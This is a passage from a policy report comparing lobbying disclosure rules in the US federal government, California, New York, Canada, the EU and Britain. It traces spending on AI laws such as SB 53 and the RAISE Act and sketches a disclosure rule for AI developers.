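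This rule would apply to the invented AI developer even after Ruth, its only full-time lobbyist, left. In Washington the company could end its registration and stop reporting the other $113,000 a quarter. For the same work in Sacramento, it would have to count the pay of employees who spend at least a tenth of a month on lobbying. These are Owen, the head of policy, and Paul, the strategic adviser, whose time costs about $93,000. The pay of Karen, the chief executive, would still not count, because she spends only 3% of her time on lobbying.

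New York's Lobbying Act requires anyone who expects to spend or receive more than $5,000 a year for lobbying to register, regardless of how much of their working time it takes. Karen's meetings would therefore count there.

| | Federal (LDA) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending without a registrable lobbyist | Not reported | Reported from $5,000 a quarter | Reported above $5,000 a year |
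| Bills | Named as far as practicable | Named | Named |
| Appeals to the public | Outside the definition | Counted | Counted |
| Funders of a lobbying group | Those that give over $5,000 a quarter and take an active part | Members of temporary coalitions, but not of lasting trade associations | Sources of more than $2,500 towards the lobbying, if the group spends enough on it |
| Reports | Quarterly, within 20 days | Quarterly, within about a month | Every two months, within 15 days |
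| Audits | GAO, from a small sample | Franchise Tax Board, the state's income tax agency, at random | Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government, at random |
| Civil fines | Up to $200,000, through the U.S. Attorney | Up to $5,000 a violation, from the Fair Political Practices Commission | Up to $25,000 or three times the unreported sum, from the Commission |

New York requires the most disclosure of funders. Groups must name their funders if they spend more than $15,000 a year on lobbying and that is at least 3% of their total spending. Staying out of the planning does not exempt a donor, though it exempts most trade association members under the LDA. A donor could still argue that its money paid for something else, an argument the 1946 Act also left open.

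Both states give enforcement to a body that can impose fines itself, so it can penalize a late report without a prosecutor. California's maximum fine is low for a large company, though fines for multiple violations can add up. New York's commission spent its early years defending its existence against a lawsuit by former governor Andrew Cuomo, until the state's highest court upheld the commission in February 2025.

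Filers do not have to state in California's report which side they took on a bill. Readers can often find this out from legislative committees, which publish the names of organisations that write in to support or oppose a bill.

### SB 1047 and Google's $10.7 million

Google reported spending more than $10.7 million to influence California officials between July and September 2024, the quarter in which the legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. It was the largest quarterly total from any organisation in a decade, according to CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit newsroom that analyses the state's filings.

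Google's own report suggests that sum was aimed at other legislation rather than the veto. Google paid the Computer & Communications Industry Association $7 million and the California Taxpayers Association $2.75 million for grassroots campaigns, coalition building and other public affairs work. The two associations spent $9.7 million on media consulting, and their advertisements opposed two bills that would have made some technology companies pay for journalism.

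That leaves about $950,000 for everything else. LAist noted that Google's report listed more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several agencies. Google therefore probably spent well under $1 million on SB 1047, but nobody outside the company can give a figure because California requires only a quarterly total.

In a federal report on the same activity, the LDA's definition of lobbying would have allowed Google to leave out the advertising money, report perhaps a tenth as much, and name neither association as a recipient. California's rules let CalMatters discover that most of the money had been spent on a different fight.

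The register is less useful for tracking companies that spent little. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047 publicly, according to Pluribus News, and 165 companies and organisations registered opposition. Yet OpenAI reported nearly $140,000 in lobbying expenses in California for all of 2024, its first year of lobbying there. Anthropic first reported any in 2025, so the register shows no spending for its part in the SB 1047 debate. After Wiener amended the bill in response to industry feedback, Anthropic wrote to Newsom, who would decide on it, that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs".

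### SB 53 and the September edits

The table gives lobbying totals for 2025, the year California passed SB 53, from state filings that CalMatters and Tech Policy Press analysed. The CalMatters figures appeared in Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Tech Policy Press covered the trade groups.

| Organisation | Reported California lobbying | Period |
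|---|---|---|
| Meta | at least $4.6 million | 2025 |
| Google | more than $3.5 million | 2025 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $300,000 | 2025 |
| Anthropic | more than $200,000 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | more than $155,000 | 2025 |
| TechNet (trade group) | nearly $200,000 | first half of 2025 |
| Chamber of Progress (trade group) | nearly $200,000 | first half of 2025 |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | $60,000 | first half of 2025 |
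| American Innovators Network | $40,000 | first half of 2025 |

All of these totals also cover other bills. The San Francisco Public Press, a local nonprofit newsroom, wrote that Anthropic spent $200,000 to influence SB 53, which Anthropic eventually endorsed. But that figure matches Anthropic's lobbying total for the whole year, and the bill became law in September, so the amount for SB 53 alone was presumably smaller.

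The same difficulty arose with AB 1064, a separate bill on children and chatbots. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind it, said that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the session's last week. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, found that Google and Meta both listed her bill and that their spending had jumped in the second half of the year. That increase is consistent with her claim, but it covers six months and many bills, so it cannot confirm what the two companies spent on her bill in one week.

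Lobbying totals also exclude money for elections. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) calculated in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that technology interests supplied at least a fifth of the contributions to outside groups in California's 2026 legislative races.

The more important gap concerns the text of the law. In July 2025 SB 53 still required independent audits and set fines of up to $10 million. Amendments in late August and early September removed the audit requirement, cut the maximum fine to $1 million and limited whistleblower protection to employees in certain safety roles. They also narrowed the duty to report theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, to thefts that caused death or injury. A California Legislature analysis lists other changes, including an increase in the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500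 million.

None of these records shows who asked for which change. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes followed discussions with the governor's office, companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had given technical assistance and Wiener had talked to TechNet. When the newspaper asked about individual edits, the staff replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but withheld direct communications with Wiener or his staff, under an exemption that allows the legislature to do so.

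The San Francisco Public Press attributes much of the weakening to industry pressure, and companies did want several of these changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, said developers had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and about insiders who might use the protections unfairly. But Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last attempt, and he might have cut the bill back without any lobbying. Readers cannot distinguish between these explanations using a register that lists "SB 53" beside a quarterly total.

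The disclosure also came too late to inform legislators' votes. Companies' reports for July to September were not due until the end of October, a month after Newsom had signed the bill. A year earlier, the reports for the same quarter were also due after he had acted on SB 1047.

California keeps one record with no close federal counterpart. When a company gives $5,000 or more to a charity or other body at an official's request, the official must disclose it as a "behested payment". Meta made 34 such payments in 2025, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of officials including Newsom. Google made a $10,000 payment in June 2025 at Wiener's request, while SB 53 was before the legislature. A gift of that size to a nonprofit is poor evidence of influence, and Google took no public position on SB 53. Newsom's spokesperson said the payments did not influence state decisions.

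### The RAISE Act after the vote

New York's governor may wait until the end of the year to act on a bill and can bargain in private over "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature agrees to pass after the bill is signed. Most of the fight over the RAISE Act therefore took place between the June vote and Governor Hochul's signature on 19 December 2025, when the people to persuade were Hochul and her staff.

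Technology companies had increased their spending on AI policy in New York since 2023, according to state data cited in Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Anthropic first registered there in July 2025, a month after the legislature voted. Bloomberg Government's companion piece, *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025), reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act.

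AI companies were still minor lobbying clients in Albany. Lobbyists earned a record $384.8 million from state and local work in 2025, and the gambling and short-term rental industries were among the biggest spenders (Mann, 2026, *NY lobbyists raked in a record $384.8 million last year*).

The American Innovators Network ran the best-documented campaign against the bill. Its *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* names Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator among the group's partners. In a clear example of grassroots lobbying, another of its pages, *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, asked readers to tell Hochul to veto the RAISE Act.

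Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that in New York the network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms. One contract, with J Strategies, described "hyperlocal activation services", which meant recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and mobilising others through petitions, social media and community outreach.

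The state filings gave the plan and the price of the contracts. For the advertisements, Transformer used the technology companies' own records, which showed almost $60,000 spent on Google and between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook. The Google ads appeared more than six million times. X publishes no spending figures, so the cost of the network's advertising there is unknown.

Transformer's article appeared in early October, more than two months before Hochul signed. In California, the equivalent reports would not yet have been due. Because New York requires reports every two months, a journalist could describe a campaign while the governor was still deciding. This is probably the greatest advantage of two-monthly reports over quarterly ones.

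The bill changed even though lobbying on it was disclosed. Hochul first proposed a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders strengthened before she signed the bill, according to City & State NY (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that lobbyists argued for uniform state laws and negotiated changes that brought the text closer to California's SB 53. The later amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

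Gounardes said the governor's office had insisted on the Californian approach and that he had felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists. Yet 73 of the 79 letters to legislators supported the original bill. Such letters don't show how much their writers spent on lobbying, and lobbying reports usually omit the filer's position, so a reader with only one of these sources could easily misjudge which side was winning.

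Both sides also raised money for Hochul, who would decide on the bill, at events that lobbying reports do not cover. The San Francisco Public Press, citing The New York Times, reported that a Manhattan fundraiser Bores co-hosted in October brought in nearly $250,000 for her re-election. Hochul also raised money in San Francisco with the help of Ron Conway, an investor who backed Leading the Future.

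### Anthropic in Washington and Sacramento

Anthropic's reports allow the closest comparison between a state register and the federal one, because CalMatters has published the company's California figures for the first half of 2026.

| First half of 2026 | Federal | California |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending | $3.53 million | nearly $90,000 |
| Change from 2025 | Nearly three times the first half of 2025 | A little below 2025's average pace |
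| Subjects | Export controls, the Pentagon dispute, numbered bills and broad topics | Data centre policy, among others |
| Side taken | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic's federal spending was about 39 times its California spending, which fits a half-year dominated by its disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. Someone who read only the federal reports would not learn that Anthropic had also paid a lobbyist to influence California's decisions on data centres. (A reader should not simply add the two totals for every company, because federal reports that use the tax definition may already include state lobbying.)

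*The Data Center Backlash Is Here* (Ortiz and Johnson, 2026) counted Anthropic among the companies spending on the data centre side in California, but a spokesperson said the company neither supported nor opposed any specific bill in the state. That could be true, since a company can pay someone to seek small changes or to follow a subject. A box in the state's register for "support", "oppose" or "seeking amendment" would have settled the question.

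Ortiz and Johnson also found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft did not appear in the filings as direct lobbyists on data centres that session. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, did appear, spending roughly $60,000 in six months and opposing nearly every bill that would regulate the facilities. Its filing shows the bills it opposed, but not how far each member agreed or what share each paid. New York's rule on funders would probably have revealed the larger contributions.

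When asked, Pacific Gas & Electric said that less than 5% of the $2.86 million it spent on lobbying from April to June, or at most about $143,000, had gone on data centre issues. Its answer suggests that companies can estimate their lobbying spending by subject, which weakens the objection that such a breakdown is impractical.

### Do stricter state laws change anything?

California's records, unlike federal reports, let researchers compare organisations' public positions with the outcomes of bills. CalMatters (2025) did this and found that two large unions, the Service Employees International Union and the California Teachers Association, got the outcome they wanted nearly 70% of the time. Each had spent more than $3 million on lobbying in the previous year. The same method would work for AI developers that state their positions. But a high success rate need not mean much influence, because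 an organisation can endorse bills that were going to pass anyway.

To test whether disclosure itself changes conduct, researchers need to compare places with different rules. Political scientists have compared American states in this way since the early 1990s, usually starting by scoring each state's lobbying law. Adam Newmark's *Measuring State Legislative Lobbying Regulation, 1990–2003* (2005) gives each state up to 18 points, based on how broadly it defines lobbying, what it forbids and what it makes lobbyists disclose.

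Such a score mixes disclosure with limits, so a ban on certain payments counts the same as a duty to report spending. It also measures the statute, not its enforcement. The 1946 Act required a sworn list of everyone who received $10, so it would have scored quite well on disclosure.

The early studies asked whether strict laws reduced the number of lobbyists. Margaret Brinig, Randall Holcombe and Linda Schwartzstein argued in *The Regulation of Lobbyists* (1993) that they did, because the rules worked as a barrier to entry. Keith Hamm, Andrew Weber and Bruce Anderson argued in 1994 that laws and their enforcement affected how many lobbyists registered. David Lowery and Virginia Gray re-examined the question in *How Some Rules Just Don't Matter* (1997) and concluded that strict laws did not reduce the number. They found that the size of a state and its economy explained far more about how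 many groups lobbied there.

The disagreement is hard to settle because the number of names on a register is a poor measure of lobbying. A broader definition adds names even if the amount of lobbying stays the same, as happened in Washington in 1996, when registrations rose to about 2.4 times the old level. Heavier duties may remove names without reducing lobbying. When the two effects cancel out, a study of registrations will show no effect from the law, although the register has become both broader and easier to evade.

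James Strickland's *A Paradox of Political Reform* (2019) argues that stricter rules can lead some interests in the states to lobby without registering. The argument fits the lobbyists who left the federal register after 2007 but stayed with the same employers. Its weakness is that researchers cannot count unregistered lobbying directly and have to infer it from other evidence, a problem GAO also faced in 1991.

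Patrick Flavin's *Lobbying Regulations and Political Equality in the American States* (2015) compared how closely each state's policies matched the opinions of richer and poorer residents. In states with stricter lobbying laws, policy reflected the two groups' opinions more equally. This is the most encouraging result for reformers, but it is a correlation between states that differ in many other ways. A strong tradition of clean government, for example, might lead a state both to adopt strict lobbying laws and to listen more to poorer voters. The result also can't show whether reporting duties or bans account for the difference.

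Corruption is even harder to use as a measure, because researchers mostly count convictions, and a disclosure law can raise convictions by exposing more crimes while it deters others. *Sunshine as Disinfectant* (2014), by Adriana Cordis and Patrick Warren, separates these effects for public records laws, which let citizens request government documents. In states that switched from a weak law to a strong one, corruption convictions of state and local officials roughly doubled and then declined, a pattern consistent with officials committing about 20% fewer corrupt acts.

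The study has a stronger design than the comparisons of lobbying laws because it follows the same states before and after a change. But it still relies on an interpretation of the later decline, which prosecutors' priorities could also affect. It also concerns corruption, which is a crime, while nearly all lobbying is legal. The laws it examined let anyone request the documents themselves, whereas people who consult a register rely on a lobbyist's own summary. California exempts its legislators' correspondence from such requests, which is why the Public Press could not find out who had asked for the September edits to SB 53.

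## Lobbying registers in Canada and the European Union

Canada and the European Union publish the names of officials a company has met, such as a Canadian minister or European commissioner, and roughly what they discussed. American lobbying reports leave out these names. The Canadian and EU systems otherwise have little in common. Canada's register is based on a statute with criminal penalties, and companies do not have to report their spending. Companies on the EU register are asked to report a budget, but the register is based on an agreement among the EU institutions that does not legally bind lobbyists.

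### Canada: meetings instead of money

Two years before Canada had a federal lobbying law, Abrams and Sachs described the failings of the 1946 Act in a Canadian parliamentary journal, as a lesson for other legislatures. They argued that these failings arose partly because Congress had never made clear whether it wanted to deter abuses or inform the public.

Canada's Parliament aimed only to inform the public about lobbying, and at first it required little disclosure. The Lobbyists Registration Act of 1988 made paid lobbyists register, but nobody had to report what a lobbyist earned or a client spent. The present Lobbying Act doesn't require this either, so the public cannot tell whether an AI company spends $50,000 or $5 million a year on lobbying. Since 2008, however, Canada has had an independent Commissioner of Lobbying, who reports to Parliament, and monthly reports of meetings with senior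 officials, both of which the United States lacks.

A registration lists the client or employer, its parent and subsidiary companies, the lobbyists, their former federal posts, the institutions they approach and the matters they raise. It also shows whether they use conversations, letters or appeals to the public. The lobbyist must then report every conversation arranged in advance with a "designated public office holder", a category that includes ministers, members of Parliament and the most senior civil servants, by the 15th of the following month.

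Lobbyists filed a record 39,879 of these reports in the year to March 2026, according to the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026). Members of Parliament appear in 13,752 of them, ministers in 2,843, and deputy ministers and the two ranks just below them in 9,541. Most officials in those three ranks are career civil servants, whom the LDA generally does not cover. Canadian reports are also due sooner. A meeting on 1 January must be reported by 15 February in Canada, while the LDA report for that quarter is due on 20 April.

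A letter, an email or a chance conversation at a conference does not require a monthly report. The registration would show that a company writes to a department, but not how often or to whom.

The annual report gives no figure for AI because it does not break lobbying down by industry. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department that handles AI policy, appeared in more meeting reports than any other institution except the House of Commons. AI is not among the five most common subjects, but "economic development" and "industry" are, and a developer could describe its lobbying under either. The practical way to follow an AI company is to search the registry for its name or set up an alert. The alerts are free and email subscribers when a company meets a minister, but only 272 people set them up in 2025–26, for a total of 489.

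### From 32 hours to eight

Outside consultants in Canada must register for every client, however little they lobby. A company that uses its own staff must register only when their combined lobbying would amount to a "significant part of the duties" of one employee. The statute does not quantify "significant", so the Commissioner of Lobbying sets the threshold. From 2009 it was 32 hours in four weeks, or 20% of a full-time job, a threshold Canada had borrowed from American law.

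Commissioner Nancy Bélanger announced in July 2025 that the registration threshold would fall to eight hours, and the change took effect on 19 January 2026. In the Office's news release, *Commissioner of Lobbying issues new interpretation bulletin lowering the registration threshold* (2025), she said the old threshold was too high and had let considerable lobbying go unregistered. According to the Office's annual report, the American law that supplied the 20% figure does not contain the phrase "significant part of the duties". Bélanger made clear that she was acting because Parliament had not. The Act requires a review every five years, but the last one, in 2012, led to no changes.

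The bulletin itself, *Significant part of duties registration threshold for organizations and corporations*, shows how quickly a company can reach eight hours. One employee takes three hours to draft a letter to an official. Two others spend three hours between them on an information package, and four people attend a half-hour meeting, which counts as two hours. The company then has two months to register. Hours spent on appeals to the public count as well, so Canada has included the grassroots lobbying that Congress twice dropped. (Talks about winning a government contract do not count for in-house staff, which is a convenient exception for a developer that sells its models to departments.)

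Suppose Ruth, the lobbyist, and Paul, the strategic adviser, have both left the invented AI developer. Owen, the head of policy, spends 15% of his time on lobbying, or 24 hours in four weeks, and Karen, the chief executive, spends about five hours. Their total is about 29 hours, so the company would not have had to register in Canada in 2025 but would in 2026. A registered corporation must list every senior officer who lobbies, so Karen's name would appear, although it would not appear on an LD-2. The company would also have to report any meeting she arranged with a minister.

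The threshold comes close to covering automated letters. If supervision counted as drafting, a manager who spent two hours a week supervising an AI agent as it wrote to every member of Congress would reach exactly eight hours in four weeks, but 90 minutes a week would not be enough. A company that hires an agency to run a large advertising campaign may also use too few of its own employees' hours to have to register.

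The change has clearly increased registrations so far, but by how much is uncertain. Bélanger told a parliamentary committee in March that 70 new organisations and corporations had registered since the change, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. By 5 May the number was 211. This acceleration is to be expected, because companies had two months to file after reaching the registration threshold. Penrose (2026), in *Corporate employee lobbying up more than 70% after changes to registration requirements*, reported that corporations' in-house registrations in January were more than double the five-year monthly average.

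The total number of active registrations is a poorer guide to the new rule's effect, although the annual report emphasizes it. The total rose from 5,787 in April 2025 to a record of about 7,500 in March 2026, but it had already reached 7,005 in December, before the rule applied. Most registrations also come from consultants, whom the rule did not affect.

Bélanger would go further and require every employer whose staff lobby to register by default, with a few exceptions. When an MP asked how many more registrants that would add, she said she was not sure. One indication comes from British Columbia, which tightened its own law in 2020. Another MP, Gabriel Hardy, said at the House of Commons committee's hearings that registrations there had doubled. He also asked how much paperwork this had caused. Paperwork is the usual objection to a low threshold, and a small charity could reach eight hours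 in a month by writing one careful submission.

### How Canada checks the reports

Each month the Commissioner's office takes a 5% sample of new meeting reports and asks the officials named in them whether the reports are correct. This is a better test than GAO's, which relies on documents that the lobbyists supply. In 2025–26 the office sent officials 1,833 reports. They confirmed 1,545 and found mistakes in 191, about 11% of those they responded to.

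Most of the mistakes do not look like concealment. The most common were wrong names or titles (59 cases) and listed officials who, when asked, said they had not attended (53). Only 33 reports left out a senior official who had attended. But the office can check only the reports it receives, so the sample excludes meetings that nobody reported.

Lobbyists filed 8.4% of registrations and 5.5% of meeting reports late. Both rates are far below those GAO found under the 1946 Act. Consultants filed 95% of the late new registrations, though they face the simplest rule about when to register.

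The Commissioner's staff also look for people who may be missing from the register, which no one in Washington does. They wrote to five people whose new jobs in lobbying had been in the news, and 13 of the 20 preliminary assessments they opened during the year came from their own monitoring rather than tips. The office has about 35 employees and a budget of C$6.4 million.

Punishment is the weak part of Canada's system. The maximum penalties include fines of up to $200,000 and imprisonment, according to the law firm article *Surge in federal lobbying registrations projected with lowered registration threshold*, on Mondaq, but the Commissioner cannot fine anybody. She refers suspected offences to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which returned three files in 2025–26 without laying charges and still had four others in March. The only prosecution in progress is that of Gerald Paulin,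 whom she referred to the police in September 2020. Police charged him in March 2024 with failing to file a return and with taking a payment that depended on the result of his lobbying. A hearing to confirm his trial is set for 11 December 2026, more than six years after the referral.

*A Weak Lapdog* (2026), a report by the campaign group Democracy Watch, calls the Commissioner's enforcement record from 2018 to 2025 "negligently weak". The criticism has some support, since last year she closed 33 cases at the preliminary stage, 21 of them because she thought an investigation unnecessary to secure compliance. The Commissioner blames the law, and has asked Parliament for powers to impose fines, compulsory training and temporary bans on lobbying. Both complaints can be right. A regulator whose only serious tool is a police referral will tend to let small breaches go, as the Justice Department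 did under the 1946 Act, but she did not have to close as many cases as she did. A parliamentary committee began the overdue review of Canada's Lobbying Act in March 2026.

### The European register and its access rule

The European Parliament and the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, created a joint Transparency Register in 2011. The Council, where national governments meet, joined in 2021. The register broadly covers attempts to influence EU policy, including indirect ones such as communication campaigns, and has no threshold of hours or money. Staying off it is not illegal, and because it rests on an agreement among the institutions rather than on legislation, it cannot carry fines.

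The EU institutions regulate lobbying through rules on their own officials. Under a principle called "conditionality", certain officials may meet only registered lobbyists, and certain activities are open only to registered lobbyists. An AI company that wants to see a commissioner must first register, declare its interests and budget, and accept a code of conduct. If it doesn't update its entry every year, the register sends automatic reminders. The secretariat then suspends the entry and finally removes it, and the company loses its access.

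How compulsory this is depends on whom the company wants to meet.

| Institution | Registration needed to | Meetings published |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Meet any of more than 1,400 officials, including commissioners and their personal staff | Yes, with minutes |
| Parliament | Get an access pass, speak at a committee hearing or co-host an event; not needed to meet a member | Scheduled meetings of members and their assistants |
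| Council | Meet the most senior managers of its secretariat | No general duty |

When the European Court of Auditors, the EU's own auditor, examined the register in April 2024, the Commission required lobbyists to register only before meeting commissioners, their personal staff or directors-general, who run its departments. Most of the people who draft laws rank lower, so lobbyists could meet them without registering. The Commission widened the rule in December 2024, and the register grew sharply. Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, counted 17,269 registered organisations in April 2026, of which 4,112 had joined during 2025. In most earlier years, new registrations numbered in the hundreds.

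Kergueno works for Transparency International's EU office, which had campaigned for the wider rule, but the timing supports his view that the rule caused most of the growth. Refusing to meet unregistered organisations seems to be an effective way of getting them to register, at least when they need the meeting. No prosecutor has to act, but officials must check the register before they accept an invitation, and the auditors found few internal controls to make sure they did.

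The published records also show which organisations meet Commission officials. Officials logged 27,523 meetings in less than a year and a half from December 2024, more than in the previous five-year term. The increase reflects the wider duty to report and is weak evidence that lobbying grew. Five hundred organisations took part in 47% of the meetings, and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in 16%.

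Parliament's lists are harder to use because members type in the names of the groups they meet, and only slightly more than half consistently use the registered name. A search for one company can therefore miss meetings. Both institutions list scheduled meetings, but the auditors noted that emails and unscheduled phone calls did not count. Under the Commission's definition at the time, even a one-to-one phone call about a law was not a meeting.

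### Budgets that companies declare themselves

Each year, companies on the EU register declare a range for what they spend on lobbying the EU. Meta declares "€10 million+", the most of any company, according to *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a report by the campaign groups LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory. Amazon declares at least €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. The 23 technology companies and associations that declare €1 million or more spend at least €73 million between them, 58% more than in 2020.

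The number covers all of a company's lobbying, from AI to privacy to the energy use of data centres, and is for the last year the company filed, which may differ from its rivals'. Meta's real figure could be well above €10 million. Registrants also don't all declare on the same basis. Organisations that call themselves non-commercial give their whole budget and main funders instead of a lobbying budget, but those that say they represent only their own interests or their members' can leave out their funding. The auditors found that 1,207 of 3,529 registered NGOs and similar bodies had done this.

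Some entries are wrong. The European Biogas Association reported a budget of less than €100,000, but also the equivalent of 12 full-time lobbyists and €156,000 in payments to consultants. After the campaign groups complained about such cases in 2025, the register's secretariat made registrants change or withdraw declarations worth €47.7 million. The groups cite that figure as evidence of bad data, which it is, but it isn't evidence of hidden lobbying on that scale. Only €2.45 million of it came from companies that had declared too little. The other 95% came from organisations that had overstated their spending or should not have had the entry at all.

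### Complaints and removals

Between 2019 and 2022 the secretariat removed an average of 990 registrants a year, nearly all because they had failed a quality check or had not updated their entries. The auditors found that only six removals followed a complaint and investigation, and that only one of the six organisations was barred from registering again. Bans can last up to two years. By comparison, Germany, whose register is compulsory by law, can fine a lobbyist up to €50,000 for deliberately failing to register.

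In 2022 the EU register's secretariat had the equivalent of ten full-time staff, borrowed from three institutions, for more than 12,000 registrants. Canada's Commissioner has 35 for about 4,300 organisations and corporations. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, found "maladministration" in the secretariat's handling of two complaints, and told it to seek more information from registrants and verify doubtful claims. The secretariat replied, in a *Note on the concrete actions taken by the Secretariat*, that its investigations were already thorough. Agence Europe reported that Jorg Kristijan Petrovič, the auditor responsible for the 2024 report, wanted the institutions to strengthen the register so that it would not become "a paper tiger".

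Corporate Europe Observatory complained in 2025 that MCC Brussels, a think tank with close links to the former Hungarian prime minister Viktor Orbán, had not disclosed its budget or funders. Four months into the investigation, the think tank declared a budget of €6.3 million. The secretariat later suspended it, according to The Brussels Times' *Orbán-linked Brussels think tank loses access to EU institutions*. MCC Brussels denied wrongdoing, called the decision an attempt to silence it, and said it would keep publishing and dealing with the institutions.

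Members of Parliament may still meet a suspended organisation, and it can still address the public. Suspension would hurt a company like Google or Microsoft more, because the company would lose its meetings with the Commission officials who draft and enforce the rules on its products. The threat of suspension is therefore strongest for organisations with the most access to officials.

### What the register showed about the AI Act

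The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk, puts the heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk, and sets separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral all had reason to lobby over how the Act defined these categories. A declared lobbying budget does not show how much a company spent on the Act, and a meeting list shows that the company talked to an official about AI but not what it asked for.

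In June 2023 Time magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials the previous September. Time had to obtain it from the European Commission through a freedom of information request. In the paper, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was meanwhile publicly calling for governments to regulate AI. As OpenAI wanted, the final AI Act did not make general-purpose models high-risk by default, but it did place separate obligations on their developers. Other companies had made the same argument, so the paper is evidence of OpenAI's position but not of its influence on the Act.

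Mistral's best way to influence the EU's AI rules was probably through the French government. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models, as Mistral had. One of Mistral's early advisers, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs. President Macron would have wanted a French AI champion even without lobbying, and outsiders can't tell how much Mistral's arguments mattered. The EU register would not help answer that question, because it covers lobbying of the EU institutions, not of national governments.

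The argument reopened in November 2025, when the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would postpone many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems and loosen parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Before drafting it, the Commission held five workshops called "reality checks". LobbyControl counted 138 attendees, including 114 companies and nine civil society organisations.

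Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compared the Commission's wording with the industry's. The clearest comparisons, including one on training AI models, concern the GDPR changes.

| Subject | What lobbyists asked for | What the Commission proposed | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training AI on personal data | Trade associations CCIA and DigitalEurope: confirm that a company's "legitimate interest" is a legal basis | A new article that allows it on that basis | Close |
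| Data under a code instead of a name | DigitalEurope: not personal data if the recipient cannot reasonably identify the person | Not personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person | Close |
| Requests to see one's own data | Google: let companies refuse if a reply would take disproportionate effort | Let companies refuse if the person is abusing the right | Loose |
| Decisions made entirely by machine | Insurance Europe: allow them, with safeguards | Allow them where a contract requires a decision, even if a human could make it | Partial |

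A close match does not prove that the lobbying worked. The Commission had its own reasons, since a 2024 report it commissioned from Mario Draghi had named data protection and the AI Act as burdens on European companies. The EU's highest court had also moved in the same direction on coded data two months before the proposal. The authors, who oppose the package, credit the insurance industry, not the technology companies, with the change on automated decisions. Meta told the Irish government that the omnibus "falls significantly short" of what it wanted.

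The comparison was possible only because the texts were public. The associations' wording came partly from the Commission's open consultation. Google's came from an August 2025 paper to the German government, which is public because Germany's lobbying register publishes position papers. The German register therefore showed the sentence Google wanted in an EU law, while the EU's own register showed Google's budget and meetings.

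Using the meeting lists, the two campaign groups found that Google, Microsoft and Meta met far-right groups in the European Parliament more often in the run-up to the omnibus, The Brussels Times reported in *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory attributed this largely to the far right's support for deregulation. Companies often spend time with politicians who already agree with them, and the lists cannot show whether the meetings changed any votes.

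Part of the campaign took place in Washington. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta lobbyist, said the company would ask President Trump for help when it felt EU rules discriminated against it, and a week later Mark Zuckerberg lobbied US senators about European law. The LDA, unlike the EU register, covers conversations with US senators, but Meta's report probably does not have to name Zuckerberg.

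### Britain's narrow register

Britain's statutory register, created in 2014, contains little because its definition of lobbying is narrow. It covers only consultants registered for value-added tax who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of clients. An AI developer therefore has nothing to register when its own staff or chief executive meets a minister. A 2026 review has asked whether to drop the tax condition, but that change would still leave out in-house lobbyists. In its response, Spotlight on Corruption (2026) suggested that the register should also cover meetings with members of Parliament, and cited a survey by the Chartered Institute of Public Relations in which 80% of lobbyists agreed.

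## A disclosure rule for AI developers: design and objections

Most parts of a stricter disclosure rule for AI developers have precedents. Canada publishes meetings with ministers, New York makes lobbying groups name their funders, and the 1946 Act required lobbyists to say whether they supported or opposed a bill. No legislature has combined these parts, and none of the bills that advanced in the 2025–26 Congress would do so.

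### A duty on the company

Under the LDA, a company registers only if someone who lobbies for it meets the 20% test of working time. Congress could drop that test for AI developers and require every developer above a certain size to report, whoever does its lobbying. This would close the gap left by the 20% test and by the earlier "principal purpose" test. A developer would have to file the same report whether its chief executive holds all the meetings, it has ten lobbyists, or its AI agent writes the letters.

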